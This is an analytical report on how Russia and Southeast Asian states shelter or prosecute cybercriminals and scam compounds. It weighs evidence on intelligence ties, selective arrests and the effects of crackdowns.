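This is the clearest example of a direct link, because the indictment gives names, dates and a division of labour. It is still only an accusation, and the officers were beyond the reach of an American court. Dokuchaev is also an odd representative of the Russian state. By the time the Americans charged him, Russia had arrested him for treason in the same affair as Mikhailov and Stoyanov, accusing him of passing information about a cybercriminal to American intelligence. He was sentenced to six years and paroled in 2021. He had reportedly traded in stolen card data before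 joining the FSB under threat of prosecution. Recorded Future believes he kept making money from hacking as an officer, so some of what he did may have been for himself.

BloombergQuint's *Russian Agents Accused by U.S. of Masterminding Yahoo Hack* reports that the indictment describes threats of this kind as a way of recruiting hackers. Dmitry Artimovich, a programmer convicted of hacking offences in 2013, said in WISH-TV's *Yahoo breach spotlights links between Russian spies, hackers* that the FSB first approached him through a cellmate while he was awaiting trial. He turned the offer down and served a year and a half.

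Artimovich later received dozens of requests to hack for others. He believed they were attempts to get him to break the law so that the FSB would have leverage over him. By his account, refusing meant he had to serve his time, but he was not punished further. He was already in custody, though, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a hacker who was still free and earning well.

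### Evil Corp

American officials accuse Yakubets of working for the FSB and say that in April 2018 he was obtaining a licence from it to handle classified Russian information. Britain's National Crime Agency (2024) alleges more broadly, in *Evil Corp: Behind the Screens*, that before 2019 Russia's intelligence services tasked his group with cyber-attacks and espionage against NATO allies.

According to the agency, Yakubets was the main contact. He built, or tried to build, relationships with FSB, foreign intelligence (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU) officials. His father-in-law, Benderskiy, used his own contacts to help. After the United States sanctioned the group in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for its senior members and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

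If this is correct, the link was direct, which is how Recorded Future classes it. But the agency names no target, operation or stolen document. It cites police intelligence, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, private companies and public sources, without saying which of them supports the claim about NATO. The allegation also came out alongside new sanctions, which the British foreign minister, David Lammy, called a message to the Kremlin, according to teiss' *UK sanctions cyber crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO*. The American and British statements are not independent confirmations, because the British agency helped with the American action in 2019 and the two governments probably shared intelligence.

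The agency called Evil Corp's position privileged, and contrasted it with the usual relationship of "protection, payoffs and racketeering". Evil Corp was also unusual because Yakubets worked with his father, his brother and two cousins, and because he had a father-in-law like Benderskiy.

### The Conti and Trickbot chats

More than 60,000 leaked messages from Conti, a group of between 65 and 100 members, run from January 2021 to February 2022. Many concern salaries, time off and ransom negotiations, and a few describe dealings with the state.

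In the best-known exchange, a manager called Mango and Conti's leader, Stern, discuss an FSB request to hack Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who had been looking into the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. According to Nershi and Grossman, who drew on press accounts of the chats, the two men agreed to help because they were "patriots" and later gave the FSB stolen documents. Recorded Future says only that Conti "supposedly" targeted Bellingcat's members for the FSB.

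Stern also received information from a government insider, who warned him that the police were looking into the group again because the Americans had asked them to. The insider assured him that the police would not investigate seriously, and advised him to lie low for at least ten days.

Recorded Future, in *Dark Covenant 3.0*, adds material from the chats of Trickbot, the group whose members developed Conti:

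- A member called Professor supplied a list for the GRU to review. Some researchers think it was a list of past victims.
- Professor knew that his "paying" contacts in the SVR wanted intelligence about COVID-19. It is unclear whether he was their informant or was bribing them to avoid arrest.
- In July 2020 the group broke into Academi, an American private military company once called Blackwater. The Russian government apparently received some of the files, but the chats do not establish whether anyone had ordered the attack.

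If an FSB officer really made the Bellingcat request, it is a direct link. The Academi break-in could belong to any of the three kinds. Recorded Future says in its summary that the leaks expose "direct, tasking-level coordination", but in the body of the report it calls the evidence for tasking anecdotal and the officials unknown. The more cautious wording is more accurate. The messages were private, so the members had no obvious reason to exaggerate for outsiders, but they could still have exaggerated their connections to impress one another.

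Pseudonyms also make it hard to tell whom some claims are about. German police identify Stern as Vitalii Kovalev, whom Britain and the United States sanctioned in 2023. The National Crime Agency says he had a relationship with Russian intelligence but does not describe it. In leaked chats from another ransomware group, Black Basta, a developer claimed Trickbot's leader, "Bentley", had links to the FSB. Recorded Future takes Bentley to be Kovalev, but it also lists the name as an alias of another Trickbot member, Maksim Galochkin, so it is unclear whom the developer meant.

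Such dealings may not be common among other gangs. In the Silent Ransom Group chats that leaked in October 2026, Martin found boasts about contacts but no orders or payments from the state.

### Do attacks rise before elections?

Nershi and Grossman studied whether politics affects what the gangs do overall. Many ransomware groups run sites on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet, where they name victims to press them to pay. The researchers identified 4,194 victims in 102 countries between May 2019 and May 2022, using these sites and a security company's list. Eight groups based in Russia had attacked 1,910 of them, and 47 groups based elsewhere or of unknown origin had attacked the other 2,284.

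The Russia-based groups' victims were similar in most respects to those of other groups. American organisations made up 59% of the Russia-based groups' victims and 45% of the other groups' victims. Schools and universities made up 5.0% and 2.7% respectively. Nershi and Grossman found no significant difference in assets between the two sets among the 1,309 victims they could match with company records, although they had expected state help to let the Russia-based groups attack richer companies.

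The main test counted the daily attacks by each set of groups from February 2020 to April 2022 in each of the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The model explains the daily count as the sum of a typical level for the country, a typical level for the month, and an extra amount if a national election was no more than one, two or three months away. The extra amount is the estimated effect of the election. A second version measured only whether a country had suffered at least one attack that day.

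| Period before the election | Extra attacks a day, Russia-based groups | Extra attacks a day, other groups | Rise in the chance of at least one attack, Russia-based groups | Rise in the chance of at least one attack, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 | 6.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 | 10.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |

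All the estimates for the Russia-based groups are statistically significant, and none of those for the other groups is. The model behind the first column counts attacks, so an estimate of 0.27 means about eight extra attacks in the month before an election. Nershi and Grossman misread that column as showing increases of 27% to 42% in the chance of an attack. In the version that does measure that chance, the increase is 7 to 10 percentage points.

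Even the corrected figures are shaky. Britain held no national election in the period, which leaves five elections, and Canada and Germany voted within a week of each other. Italy's election was for president, who is chosen by members of parliament and regional delegates, so there were no polling stations to disrupt. The usual significance tests are also unreliable with only six countries.

The United States probably accounts for much of the result. An extra 0.42 attacks a day comes to nearly 40 in three months, but Italy had only about 63 victims of Russia-based groups in three years, while the United States had more than 1,100. The model treats a busy month as adding the same number of attacks in every country, so a worldwide surge in late 2020 would have left an unexplained excess in the United States just before its presidential election.

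The comparison with other groups is meant to rule out such explanations, since a general surge or a greater willingness to pay before elections should affect all gangs. But the other groups' attacks also rose, by a smaller and less certain amount. Judging by the published margins of error, the difference between the two sets of groups in the number of attacks could easily be due to chance. The study's best evidence is the difference in the probability of at least one attack, which is clearer at two and three months. That result still depends on eight groups, so one or two of them becoming busier at the right moment could have produced it.

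Nershi and Grossman considered three reasons why attacks might rise before elections. Gangs might be trying to damage election systems, Russia might want to create chaos, or hackers the state had hired for other operations might be reusing their tools to make money on the side. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly, while those on media, finance, energy and utility companies fell over the three months. Most of the rise was among other victims, which Nershi and Grossman took as tentative support for the third explanation. But attacks on ordinary companies would also rise if the gangs were simply doing more business.

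The data are also incomplete, because the study covers only gangs that publish victims' names, and a victim who pays early enough may never be listed. Nershi added in SC Media's *Research bolsters evidence of potential connection between ransomware groups and Russian government* that affiliates are hard to study. An affiliate of a Russia-based group may live in another country and have no dealings with Russian officials.

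Stanford FSI's *New Paper* summarises two further findings from a later version of the study. Companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were more likely to suffer a ransomware attack in the following months. This could be retaliation, though such companies were often large and Western, and so attractive to gangs anyway. The number of daily attacks also fell after the invasion. Nershi and Grossman suggest that Russia may have enlisted ransomware operators against Ukraine, but the war also split gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members.

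At most, the study suggests that Russia-based groups behaved somewhat differently before elections. It cannot show that anyone asked them to. Nershi and Grossman conclude that the gangs are independent businesses that have loose ties to the government and sometimes do it favours.

### Gains and costs for the state

Access to information is the best-supported gain. According to American officials, Bogachev's network included between 500,000 and a million computers at its height. Searching them for secret documents would have taken an intelligence service little effort, because the criminals had already done the difficult part by breaking in.

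The state also gets skills that it has trouble hiring. Mikhailov, then deputy head of the FSB's cyber centre, told a Recorded Future source that the centre did not have enough technical experts. The New York Times reports that the Defence Ministry tried to recruit graduates by offering a lieutenant's rank and a bed in a room shared with four other people. This was unlikely to attract a successful hacker, which may be one reason the services resorted to threats.

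Deniability is a more limited benefit. Around 2007 a programmer was selling a hacking tool called BlackEnergy on Russian-language forums for about $40. A later version helped attackers get into Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015, and researchers connect its use to Sandworm, a GRU unit. Borrowing criminal tools makes it harder to tell who is responsible, but Western investigators still named Russian agencies in this case and in the Yahoo hack. The state can also buy such tools without sheltering the people who make them.

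The gangs also bring in foreign money. Conti may have taken $180 million in 2021, and the National Crime Agency puts Evil Corp's total at $300 million or more. These sums are large for the criminals and any officer they bribe, but very small for a state of Russia's size. Some of the money is presumably spent or taxed in Russia, but none of the four cases shows ransom money reaching the state budget.

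The damage to rival countries is much larger, and the state does not have to ask for it. Any gang that avoids Russian victims will probably attack rich Western countries, because they offer the most profit. The Kremlin may welcome these attacks, but they would look the same if officials had no strategy and did not care about foreign victims.

The most visible drawback for the state is diplomatic. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, ransomware was a main topic when Presidents Biden and Putin met in June 2021. The authorities also take a risk by relying on people they do not fully control. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian investigative journalist, has said that outsourcing cyber operations distanced the government from them but left it exposed to hackers running amok. Criminals are also poor at keeping secrets, and the Conti leak revealed the FSB's interest in Bellingcat.

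Sheltering cybercriminals might also harm Russians. After his treason conviction, Stoyanov warned that giving criminals immunity in exchange for intelligence would create "patriotic thieves", and that some would fail to rob foreign banks and turn to Russian ones instead. He had reason to resent the FSB, but the Lurk gang had already stolen billions of rubles from Russian victims. Its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, claimed to have been working for Dokuchaev, though this is unconfirmed.

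The alleged tasks in all four cases predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and involve a small number of well-connected people. Leak sites, by contrast, listed 1,910 victims of Russia-based groups in three years. If the state seldom asks for anything, it probably gets too little in return to explain why it shelters so many criminals. More plausibly, leaving them alone usually does Russia little harm, and its intelligence services use particular hackers who have something they want.

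## When does Russia arrest its own cybercriminals?

If Russia leaves most hackers alone because they do it little harm, it should arrest more of them when they do it more harm. The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 was an early test. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government had colluded with the attackers. But he said they had acted from Russia and that Moscow had an obligation to deal with them, according to Zuber's *Explaining Organizational Instability in Russian Ransomware Gangs* (2023).

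### The talks and the REvil arrests

In June 2021 Biden and Putin set up a joint group of experts on ransomware. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that the Americans used it to pass on information about people in Russia who had attacked critical infrastructure in the United States. Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council, who led the Russian side, said in TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity* that the two sides also exchanged lists of critical infrastructure.

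The talks brought no quick result. REvil attacked Kaseya's customers in July 2021, and Russia made no open move against a ransomware group until 14 January 2022, when the FSB announced that it had arrested 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the United States. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Interior Ministry had taken part and that the suspects came from Moscow, St. Petersburg and other regions. Officers seized 426 million rubles, $600,000, €500,000 and about 20 expensive cars.

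The American official credited diplomacy with the arrests and said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. That attack used DarkSide's ransomware, not REvil's, but an affiliate can work for more than one group. The official did not name the man, and no one was convicted of the attack in either of the later REvil trials.

Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border at the time. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some observers thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier and now wanted a distraction. The American official saw no connection between the arrests and Ukraine but would not comment on the Kremlin's motives. Both sides may be partly right, since the FSB could have built its case on American information and then picked a politically useful day to act.

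About a week later the FSB detained four members of the card-trading group Infraud, including its founder, Andrey Novak, whom the FBI also wanted (Gray, 2022, *How Russia Is Isolating Its Own Cybercriminals*). The investigator Marat Tambiev took his record bribe in this case, and the suspects got conditional sentences, so even an arrest at the high point of cooperation with Washington could end in a private deal.

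### How the REvil case shrank to card fraud

The expert group stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Khramov said the White House had withdrawn and closed the channel. A spokesperson for the US National Security Council said only that the group had not met since the war began.

By May the prosecution of the REvil suspects had stalled, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022). Prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of shopping online with card data stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. Russian officials blamed the Americans for holding back evidence. One defence lawyer suggested releasing the men so they could help Russia's special services against Ukrainian hackers.

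Oleg Shakirov, a Moscow expert on cyber policy, dismissed the lawyer's idea as an appeal to patriotism that did not reflect official thinking. He took the complaint about evidence more seriously. He said it might look like an excuse, but police would naturally need more evidence from foreign colleagues or victims when the attacks had not targeted Russian organisations.

Later accounts of the outcome conflict, but reports from the courts are clear. Greig reports in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* that the St. Petersburg Garrison Military Court sentenced four men on 25 October 2024. Artem Zayets received four and a half years, Alexey Malozemov five, Ruslan Khansvyarov five and a half, and Daniil Puzyrevsky, the supposed leader, six. According to Paganini (2024), in *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering*, the court convicted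 all four of illegally handling payments and also convicted Khansvyarov and Puzyrevsky of using and distributing malware.

The second verdict came on 23 June 2025 from the city's Dzerzhinsky District Court, named in Stahie's *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (2025). The court sentenced Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev to five years each for card fraud, mostly against Americans, but released them immediately because of the time they had spent in custody. Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, which would explain how less than three and a half years covered a five-year sentence. The court also took two BMWs and more than $1.1 million in cash from Bessonov, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

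That article gives six and a half years as the longest sentence in the first trial, but that was the term prosecutors had requested. In *Dark Covenant 3.0*, Recorded Future misdates the arrests to 2023 and says that the men received suspended sentences. The second mistake weakens the report's argument that these sentences signal to other criminals that Russia remains safe for them, because the men spent more than three years in custody.

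Russia was still much more lenient than the United States, where a court sentenced the REvil affiliate Yaroslav Vasinskyi to 13 years in prison and ordered him to pay $16 million. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that only eight of the 14 suspects came to trial in Russia, and that the charges over attacks on foreign companies led to no convictions.

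A lack of evidence from abroad explains some of this. A tip can help police find a suspect, but a court needs evidence such as bank records and witness statements. Russian investigators, however, had the suspects' own computers and a formal way to request more evidence. According to Interfax (2025), Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume under a 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance, which he described as still in effect. His complaint was about the expert group, so it doesn't show whether Russian prosecutors ever sent a request under the treaty.

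### Arrests since 2024

Russia's next big operation was against money launderers. The payment system UAPS, founded in 2013, and the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex, launched in 2018, let criminals move money anonymously. They handled more than $1.2 billion in illicit transactions in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Russia opens criminal case against Cryptex founders*. In late September 2024, American and Dutch authorities seized domains belonging to the services. The United States also sanctioned Cryptex and Sergey Ivanov, who allegedly ran both services.

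About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee said police had carried out 148 searches and brought 96 suspects to Moscow, according to The Record's *Russia arrests nearly 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Criminal Case Against Cryptex, UAPS Payment System Creators* (2024) lists running a criminal association, illegal access to computer information and illegal banking among the charges. In December Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention, and at least two others were under house arrest.

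In April 2025 Russian authorities arrested the chief executive of Aeza, a company that rented servers to cybercriminals, and moved against other executives linked to the firm. Recorded Future thinks they acted because of a connection to drug sales inside Russia. Aeza stayed in business. After the United States sanctioned it in July, it moved some of its infrastructure to companies in Serbia and Britain but kept taking payments through Russian systems.

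Russia acted more quietly against Trickbot and Conti. German police put Fyodor Andreev, an alleged Trickbot member, on a wanted list in May 2024 as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against suppliers of ransomware groups. In July, Russian media reported his arrest. In September, a Conti member described being released by the authorities in a private chat with an associate, but did not make clear when the arrest had taken place. By October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four other alleged Trickbot members on the EU's most-wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev.

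In November 2024, Russia also arrested Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware affiliate wanted by the United States. In March 2025, it arrested people connected to Mamont, a program that steals from bank customers, mainly Russians.

In one of the latest cases, in October 2026, police detained three suspected members of DataSuckers after a theft of customer data from the Russian chain Dodo Pizza, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Moscow police detain suspected DataSuckers hackers*. A court put one of them, 19-year-old Denis Fridman, under house arrest. The group had also claimed an attack on Ukraine's largest grocery chain, from which it demanded $400,000. Fridman had reportedly attacked Ukrainian websites before joining, but police pursued him over the Dodo Pizza theft. They reportedly traced him through an internet address he accidentally exposed.

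In November the Interior Ministry announced that it had broken up a group called Vasya Grek with help from the security company Kaspersky. The group sent Russian and foreign companies emails disguised as business correspondence. When one company's accountant opened such an email, the hackers stole more than 660,000 rubles, according to Егорова's *В МВД сообщили о задержании участников хакерской группы "Вася Грек"* (2026). CNews' *В России арестованы хакеры из группировки «Вася Грек», знаменитой на всю Европу и США* (2026) reported that American and European agencies had also been looking for the group. The alleged organiser is under house arrest and two other suspects may not leave their home area, according to Life.ru's *МВД пресекло деятельность хакерской группы «Вася Грек»* (2026).

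### Are some criminals expendable?

Recorded Future, which sees Russian cybercrime as a managed market, calls this pattern selective enforcement. It argues that Western sanctions or indictments make a particular group embarrassing for Moscow. In its account, the state can arrest launderers and server companies, which seldom have secrets to offer, and spare groups like Conti.

Geopolitical Monitor reaches much the same conclusion, but it adds little independent support because it attributes the central judgement to unnamed analysts and repeats much of Recorded Future's reasoning.

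The main cases can be compared by whether foreign governments had recently applied pressure and whether the group had caused harm inside Russia.

| Case | Foreign pressure | Harm inside Russia | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil, January 2022 | Yes | None known | Eight convictions, none for ransomware attacks |
| Infraud, January 2022 | Yes | None known | Conditional sentences, after a bribe |
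| Andreev, July 2024 | Yes | None known | Unclear |
| Cryptex and UAPS, October 2024 | Yes | Illegal banking | Alleged leader in custody that December |
| Aeza, April 2025 | Sanctions came later | Link to drug sales | Company still operating in 2025 |
| DataSuckers, October 2026 | None known | Hacked Russian companies | House arrest for one suspect |
| Vasya Grek, November 2026 | Wanted abroad | Robbed Russian companies | House arrest and travel limits |

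Every group in the table had either attracted foreign pressure or done some harm in Russia. Either can lead to an arrest without anyone weighing the group's intelligence value. But the table covers only cases that became public. Foreign pressure alone is also not enough, since the four Trickbot suspects were not arrested.

Aeza is the case that fits Recorded Future's argument least well. Aeza had hosted part of Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, and had its headquarters in a former centre of the Wagner mercenary company. It was therefore useful to the state, or at least well connected, but Russia still arrested its chief executive three months before the American sanctions. Recorded Future accepts that the drug connection probably outweighed Aeza's usefulness. That is sensible, but it means that causing trouble at home can matter more than foreign pressure or value to the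 state.

REvil's members and Matveev do not fully fit the theory either, since they allegedly carried out attacks rather than just laundering the proceeds. Nobody outside the Russian services knows whether they had intelligence value, and if Recorded Future inferred from their arrests that they had none, the argument would be circular.

Some launderers have also fared better than the theory would suggest. The United States sanctioned the exchange Garantex in April 2022, and no Russian raid on the scale of the Cryptex operation is known to have followed. In August 2026 a Moscow court jailed three former police officers for 12 to 14 years over thefts from Garantex's clients, according to Moskva News Agency's *Экс-полицейские в Москве получили до 14 лет колонии за хищения с криптобиржи*. The court also ordered the officers to pay more than 31 million rubles in compensation. Two of them had worked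 in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime department. Punishing corrupt police is not the same as protecting the exchange, but Moscow does not seem to have been eager to sacrifice it.

Recorded Future mentions the possibility that the choice of targets also depends on which agency acts. The Investigative Committee led the Cryptex case, and the FSB has closer contacts with hackers who collect intelligence. This cannot fully explain the choice, because the FSB led the arrests of REvil and Infraud members.

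A better explanation for the focus on launderers may be that they are easier to prosecute. An unlicensed exchange in Russia has cash, accounts, offices and employees in the country, and prosecutors can prove illegal banking without foreign witnesses. A ransomware case needs victims and records from abroad, and the REvil prosecution stalled for lack of them. An investigator who wanted a large, successful case would choose Cryptex over Conti even if neither had connections to the intelligence services.

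In October 2025, Recorded Future also forecast that Russia would focus enforcement on low-value service providers over the next six to twelve months, with more cases like Cryptex. The DataSuckers and Vasya Grek arrests came at or just after the end of that period, and both targeted hackers who had attacked Russian companies. Two cases are too few to refute the forecast, but they fit the old rule against harming Russians better.

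Russia clearly enforces its laws against cybercriminals selectively. Conti's leaders had dealings with the security services, so their intelligence value could reasonably explain why they remain free, but most of the arrests can be explained without considering intelligence value.

### Did the talks or the arrests reduce ransomware?

The 2021 data show no sign that the talks reduced ransomware. Zuber cites Verizon's 2022 data breach report, which found a 13% rise in ransomware. But the report's data end in October 2021, so they cover only a few months after the talks began and nothing after the arrests.

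Nershi and Grossman found fewer daily attacks after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated at the time that ransom payments dropped by about 40% that year. Payments rose again to $1.25 billion in 2023, then fell by 35% in 2024, according to Chainalysis's later count.

The REvil arrests probably did not cause the 2022 decline, because REvil had already shut down in 2021. The United States had run its own operation to disrupt the group before Russia acted, according to SecurityWeek's *Four REvil Ransomware Group Members Sentenced to Prison in Russia*. The arrests could have frightened other gangs for a while, but the invasion came only six weeks later, which makes that effect almost impossible to isolate.

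The war split gangs such as Conti, which soon broke up. Some attackers also turned on Russia. It was the country most targeted by ransomware in early 2022, according to research by the security company ESET cited in The Record. In April 2022, Gray argued that sanctions on Russian banks and exchanges made it harder to turn ransoms into cash. Chainalysis attributed much of the fall in payments to victims refusing to pay.

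Zuber argues that Moscow shuts down gangs when they become a political liability, and he includes DarkSide, Conti and REvil among them. His evidence for DarkSide is largely that its closing statement sounds as if the Russian state had written it. Conti's collapse is easier to explain by the leak and its members' quarrels over the war. Of the three, Russia demonstrably acted only against REvil, which had already stopped working by then.

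### Unable or unwilling?

These cases show that Russian authorities can find and arrest cybercriminals, including ransomware suspects whose victims are abroad. They detained 14 people in several regions in the REvil operation and 96 in the Cryptex operation, and they held some of them for years. If foreign police have named a suspect and Russian police know where to look, a lack of ability therefore cannot explain why the suspect stays free.

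Trying such suspects is harder, and Russia may have lacked the evidence to convict REvil's members of attacks on American companies. But that lack of evidence is partly the result of earlier choices. Russian police and the FBI had a formal channel for joint investigations from 1994, as Zetter recounts in *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*. Dmitri Alperovitch, an American security expert, told her that Russia grew less and less interested in helping, and that the Americans had begun asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence.

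A suspect can stay free because of a Kremlin order, a bribed officer or the lack of a Russian complainant, so the arrests do not show who was unwilling to act in other cases, or why. The arrests also do not show that Russia could eliminate ransomware, since many affiliates live elsewhere and the police do not know who all those in Russia are. But Russia could question the four Trickbot suspects on the EU's list if they are still in the country.

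## Which other states shelter online crime, and how?

A ransomware gang in Russia can work from ordinary apartments as long as officials leave it alone. The online fraud industry in Cambodia and Myanmar needs large buildings, guards and thousands of workers, so it is hard to hide and depends more on its protectors. In North Korea, the government itself steals online. In Iran, hackers who spy for the state have also taken a share of ransoms, apparently without telling their superiors. Chinese criminals run many of the fraud compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, though Chinese police have pressed hardest to close them. Chinese brokers have also laundered money for North Korea.

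### Fraud compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar

A fraud compound is a guarded site where workers, often hundreds at a time, deceive strangers online. In the typical scheme, which criminals call "pig butchering", a worker befriends or courts someone over weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. The platform may let victims withdraw some "earnings" early on, so they trust it and invest more.

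Many of the workers are victims too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) describes recruiters who advertise jobs in fields such as online marketing. People who accept are held by armed guards, who beat them if they miss their quotas. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar held 220,000 forced workers. New Lines Institute's *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones* gives at least 300,000 for a wider area that includes Laos and the Philippines. Both figures are rough because nobody can count people inside guarded compounds. Some workers also come willingly. DeSombre (2026), a senior State Department official, described the workforce to the Senate as increasingly professional and "sometimes coerced".

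Southeast Asia's online fraud industry grew out of gambling. Chinese criminal groups moved casinos and betting websites to the region after Xi Jinping began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012. During the pandemic, China called many of its citizens home, and the casinos lost both customers and staff. Owners converted empty hotels and casinos into fraud compounds and used trafficked workers to staff them.

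The United States Institute of Peace estimated that compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took in $43.8 billion in 2023, equivalent to about 40% of the three countries' combined official economic output. This comparison exaggerates what those countries gained, because much of the money goes to bosses and launderers elsewhere.

In Cambodia, a compound's protector may also be a business partner. The Commission cites several reports that Sar Sokha, whose father was then interior minister, joined the China-born businessman Chen Zhi in 2017 to build the Jinbei Casino, which later became a notorious fraud centre. Sar Sokha became interior minister in 2023 and now oversees the campaign against the compounds. Hun To, a cousin of the prime minister, sat on the board of Huione Group, a financial company accused of laundering the proceeds of fraud. No court has tested these reports. If they are accurate,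 such a protector has different incentives from a Russian officer who takes a bribe to drop a case, because a business partner keeps earning only while the compound stays open.

Laos has made such a partnership official. Its government holds 20% of the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, and Chinese crime boss Zhao Wei's company runs it. The zone houses tens of thousands of people engaged in online fraud, according to the Institute of Peace. In 2022 the government awarded Zhao a medal for bravery.

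In eastern Myanmar, armed groups protect the fraud compounds. The central government does not fully control the border with Thailand, and militias there can offer land and guards in return for a share of the income. The Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that compounds in the town of Shwe Kokko paid the local militia, the Karen National Army, about $192 million a year. The militia passed half of it to Myanmar's military government, which therefore had a financial interest in compounds it later claimed to be closing. In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned another militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, and four of its leaders, saying that the militia also supported fraud centres.

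Jason Tower, who directed the Institute's work on Myanmar, is an important source for this account. In *China-Linked Transnational Organized Crime in Southeast Asia* (2025), he told the Commission that he was drawing heavily on the Institute's 2024 report. The Commission cites both, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

### The Prince Group

Chen Zhi chaired the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money through compounds that used forced labour. They seized bitcoin worth about $15 billion, and the United States and Britain sanctioned the group. The company denied the allegations.

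The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) reports that, in the indictment, prosecutors accuse the group of bribing officers of China's police and state security ministries. In return, the group allegedly received protection and advance notice of raids. The alleged arrangement resembles the Russian trade in protection, except that the officials and the compounds were in different countries. The allegation also suggests that some Chinese officers profited from an industry that their own ministries were trying to suppress.

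In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, not to the United States, whose government has the bitcoin. Cambodia had already revoked his citizenship there, which removed the usual objection to extraditing a national.

At a Senate hearing in August, DeSombre said the United States was pressing countries not to send fraud bosses to China, because it could not tell what happened to them there. The Record's *State Department says Trump raised cyber scam compound issue with Xi* (2026) quotes him as saying that some may be in prison and "others may not". Other experts suspect that China wants to keep the bosses away from American investigators, though China also has an ordinary reason to demand them, since many of their victims are Chinese.

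Prince Group still had assets after it lost its leaders. In October 2026 Cambodian authorities froze nearly $1 billion of them, linked 198 companies to the group and sought Interpol notices for at least 29 people who had fled, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026). Two weeks later the United States announced a third round of sanctions, on four people and 41 companies. The Treasury said employees had moved funds to shell companies, relatives and assistants to evade the first two rounds, according to Greig's *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (2026).

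### What the raids achieved

Cambodia began a national campaign against online scam compounds in July 2025. In late August 2026 it said it had closed more than 700 of them and had over 3,400 suspects awaiting trial (CNA, *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds*, 2026). It also claimed that none remained (Associated Press, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026). A month later an official told reporters that large compounds were gone, but the government had not published a full list of the sites it had raided (CNA, *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness*, 2026).

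The latest totals come from *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. By the end of October, Cambodia had raided 972 sites, deported 23,760 foreigners, charged and detained 5,032 suspects, and revoked 18 casino licences. If the August and October counts measure the same thing, police raided roughly 200 more sites after the government said no compounds were left.

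The totals also average about 30 people deported or detained per site, which is very few for an industry whose compounds have hundreds of workers. Either most of the sites were small, or many people had left before the police came. Mostly small sites would fit the official claim that only the large compounds have disappeared.

In March 2026 the Commission cited analysts who called the campaign a "show crackdown" meant to relieve foreign pressure. That judgement now looks too harsh, since DeSombre told senators in August that Chinese pressure had been "to some degree very successful" in reducing the number of compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. He had no obvious reason to flatter either government. But The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that Cambodia had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the compounds.

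The official account is more doubtful in Myanmar. In October 2025 the army raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, and said it had found more than 2,000 people and 30 satellite internet terminals. In July 2026 it announced the demolition of 69 buildings in Shwe Kokko. Residents quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* called the demolitions political theatre that protected the army's and the militia's income.

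Residents and officials said the Karen National Army helped the operators get away by renting local vehicles at high prices and escorting fraud workers from Shwe Kokko to the village of Kyawkayhta, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The Karen National Union, an armed group opposed to the military government, also accused Myanmar's military and its allied militias of staging raids while the networks moved. The Union is not a neutral source, and one of its own brigades operates around the village, but the reports of relocation fit an earlier pattern. When Chinese police closed compounds near China's border with Myanmar, many moved to the Thai border, and when Thailand tried to cut off their internet access, some installed satellite connections.

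Fraud compounds have also spread beyond Southeast Asia. By March 2025, about 26% of people trafficked into them were going to sites elsewhere. The American sanctions of November 2026 covered people and companies tied to compounds as far away as Madagascar.

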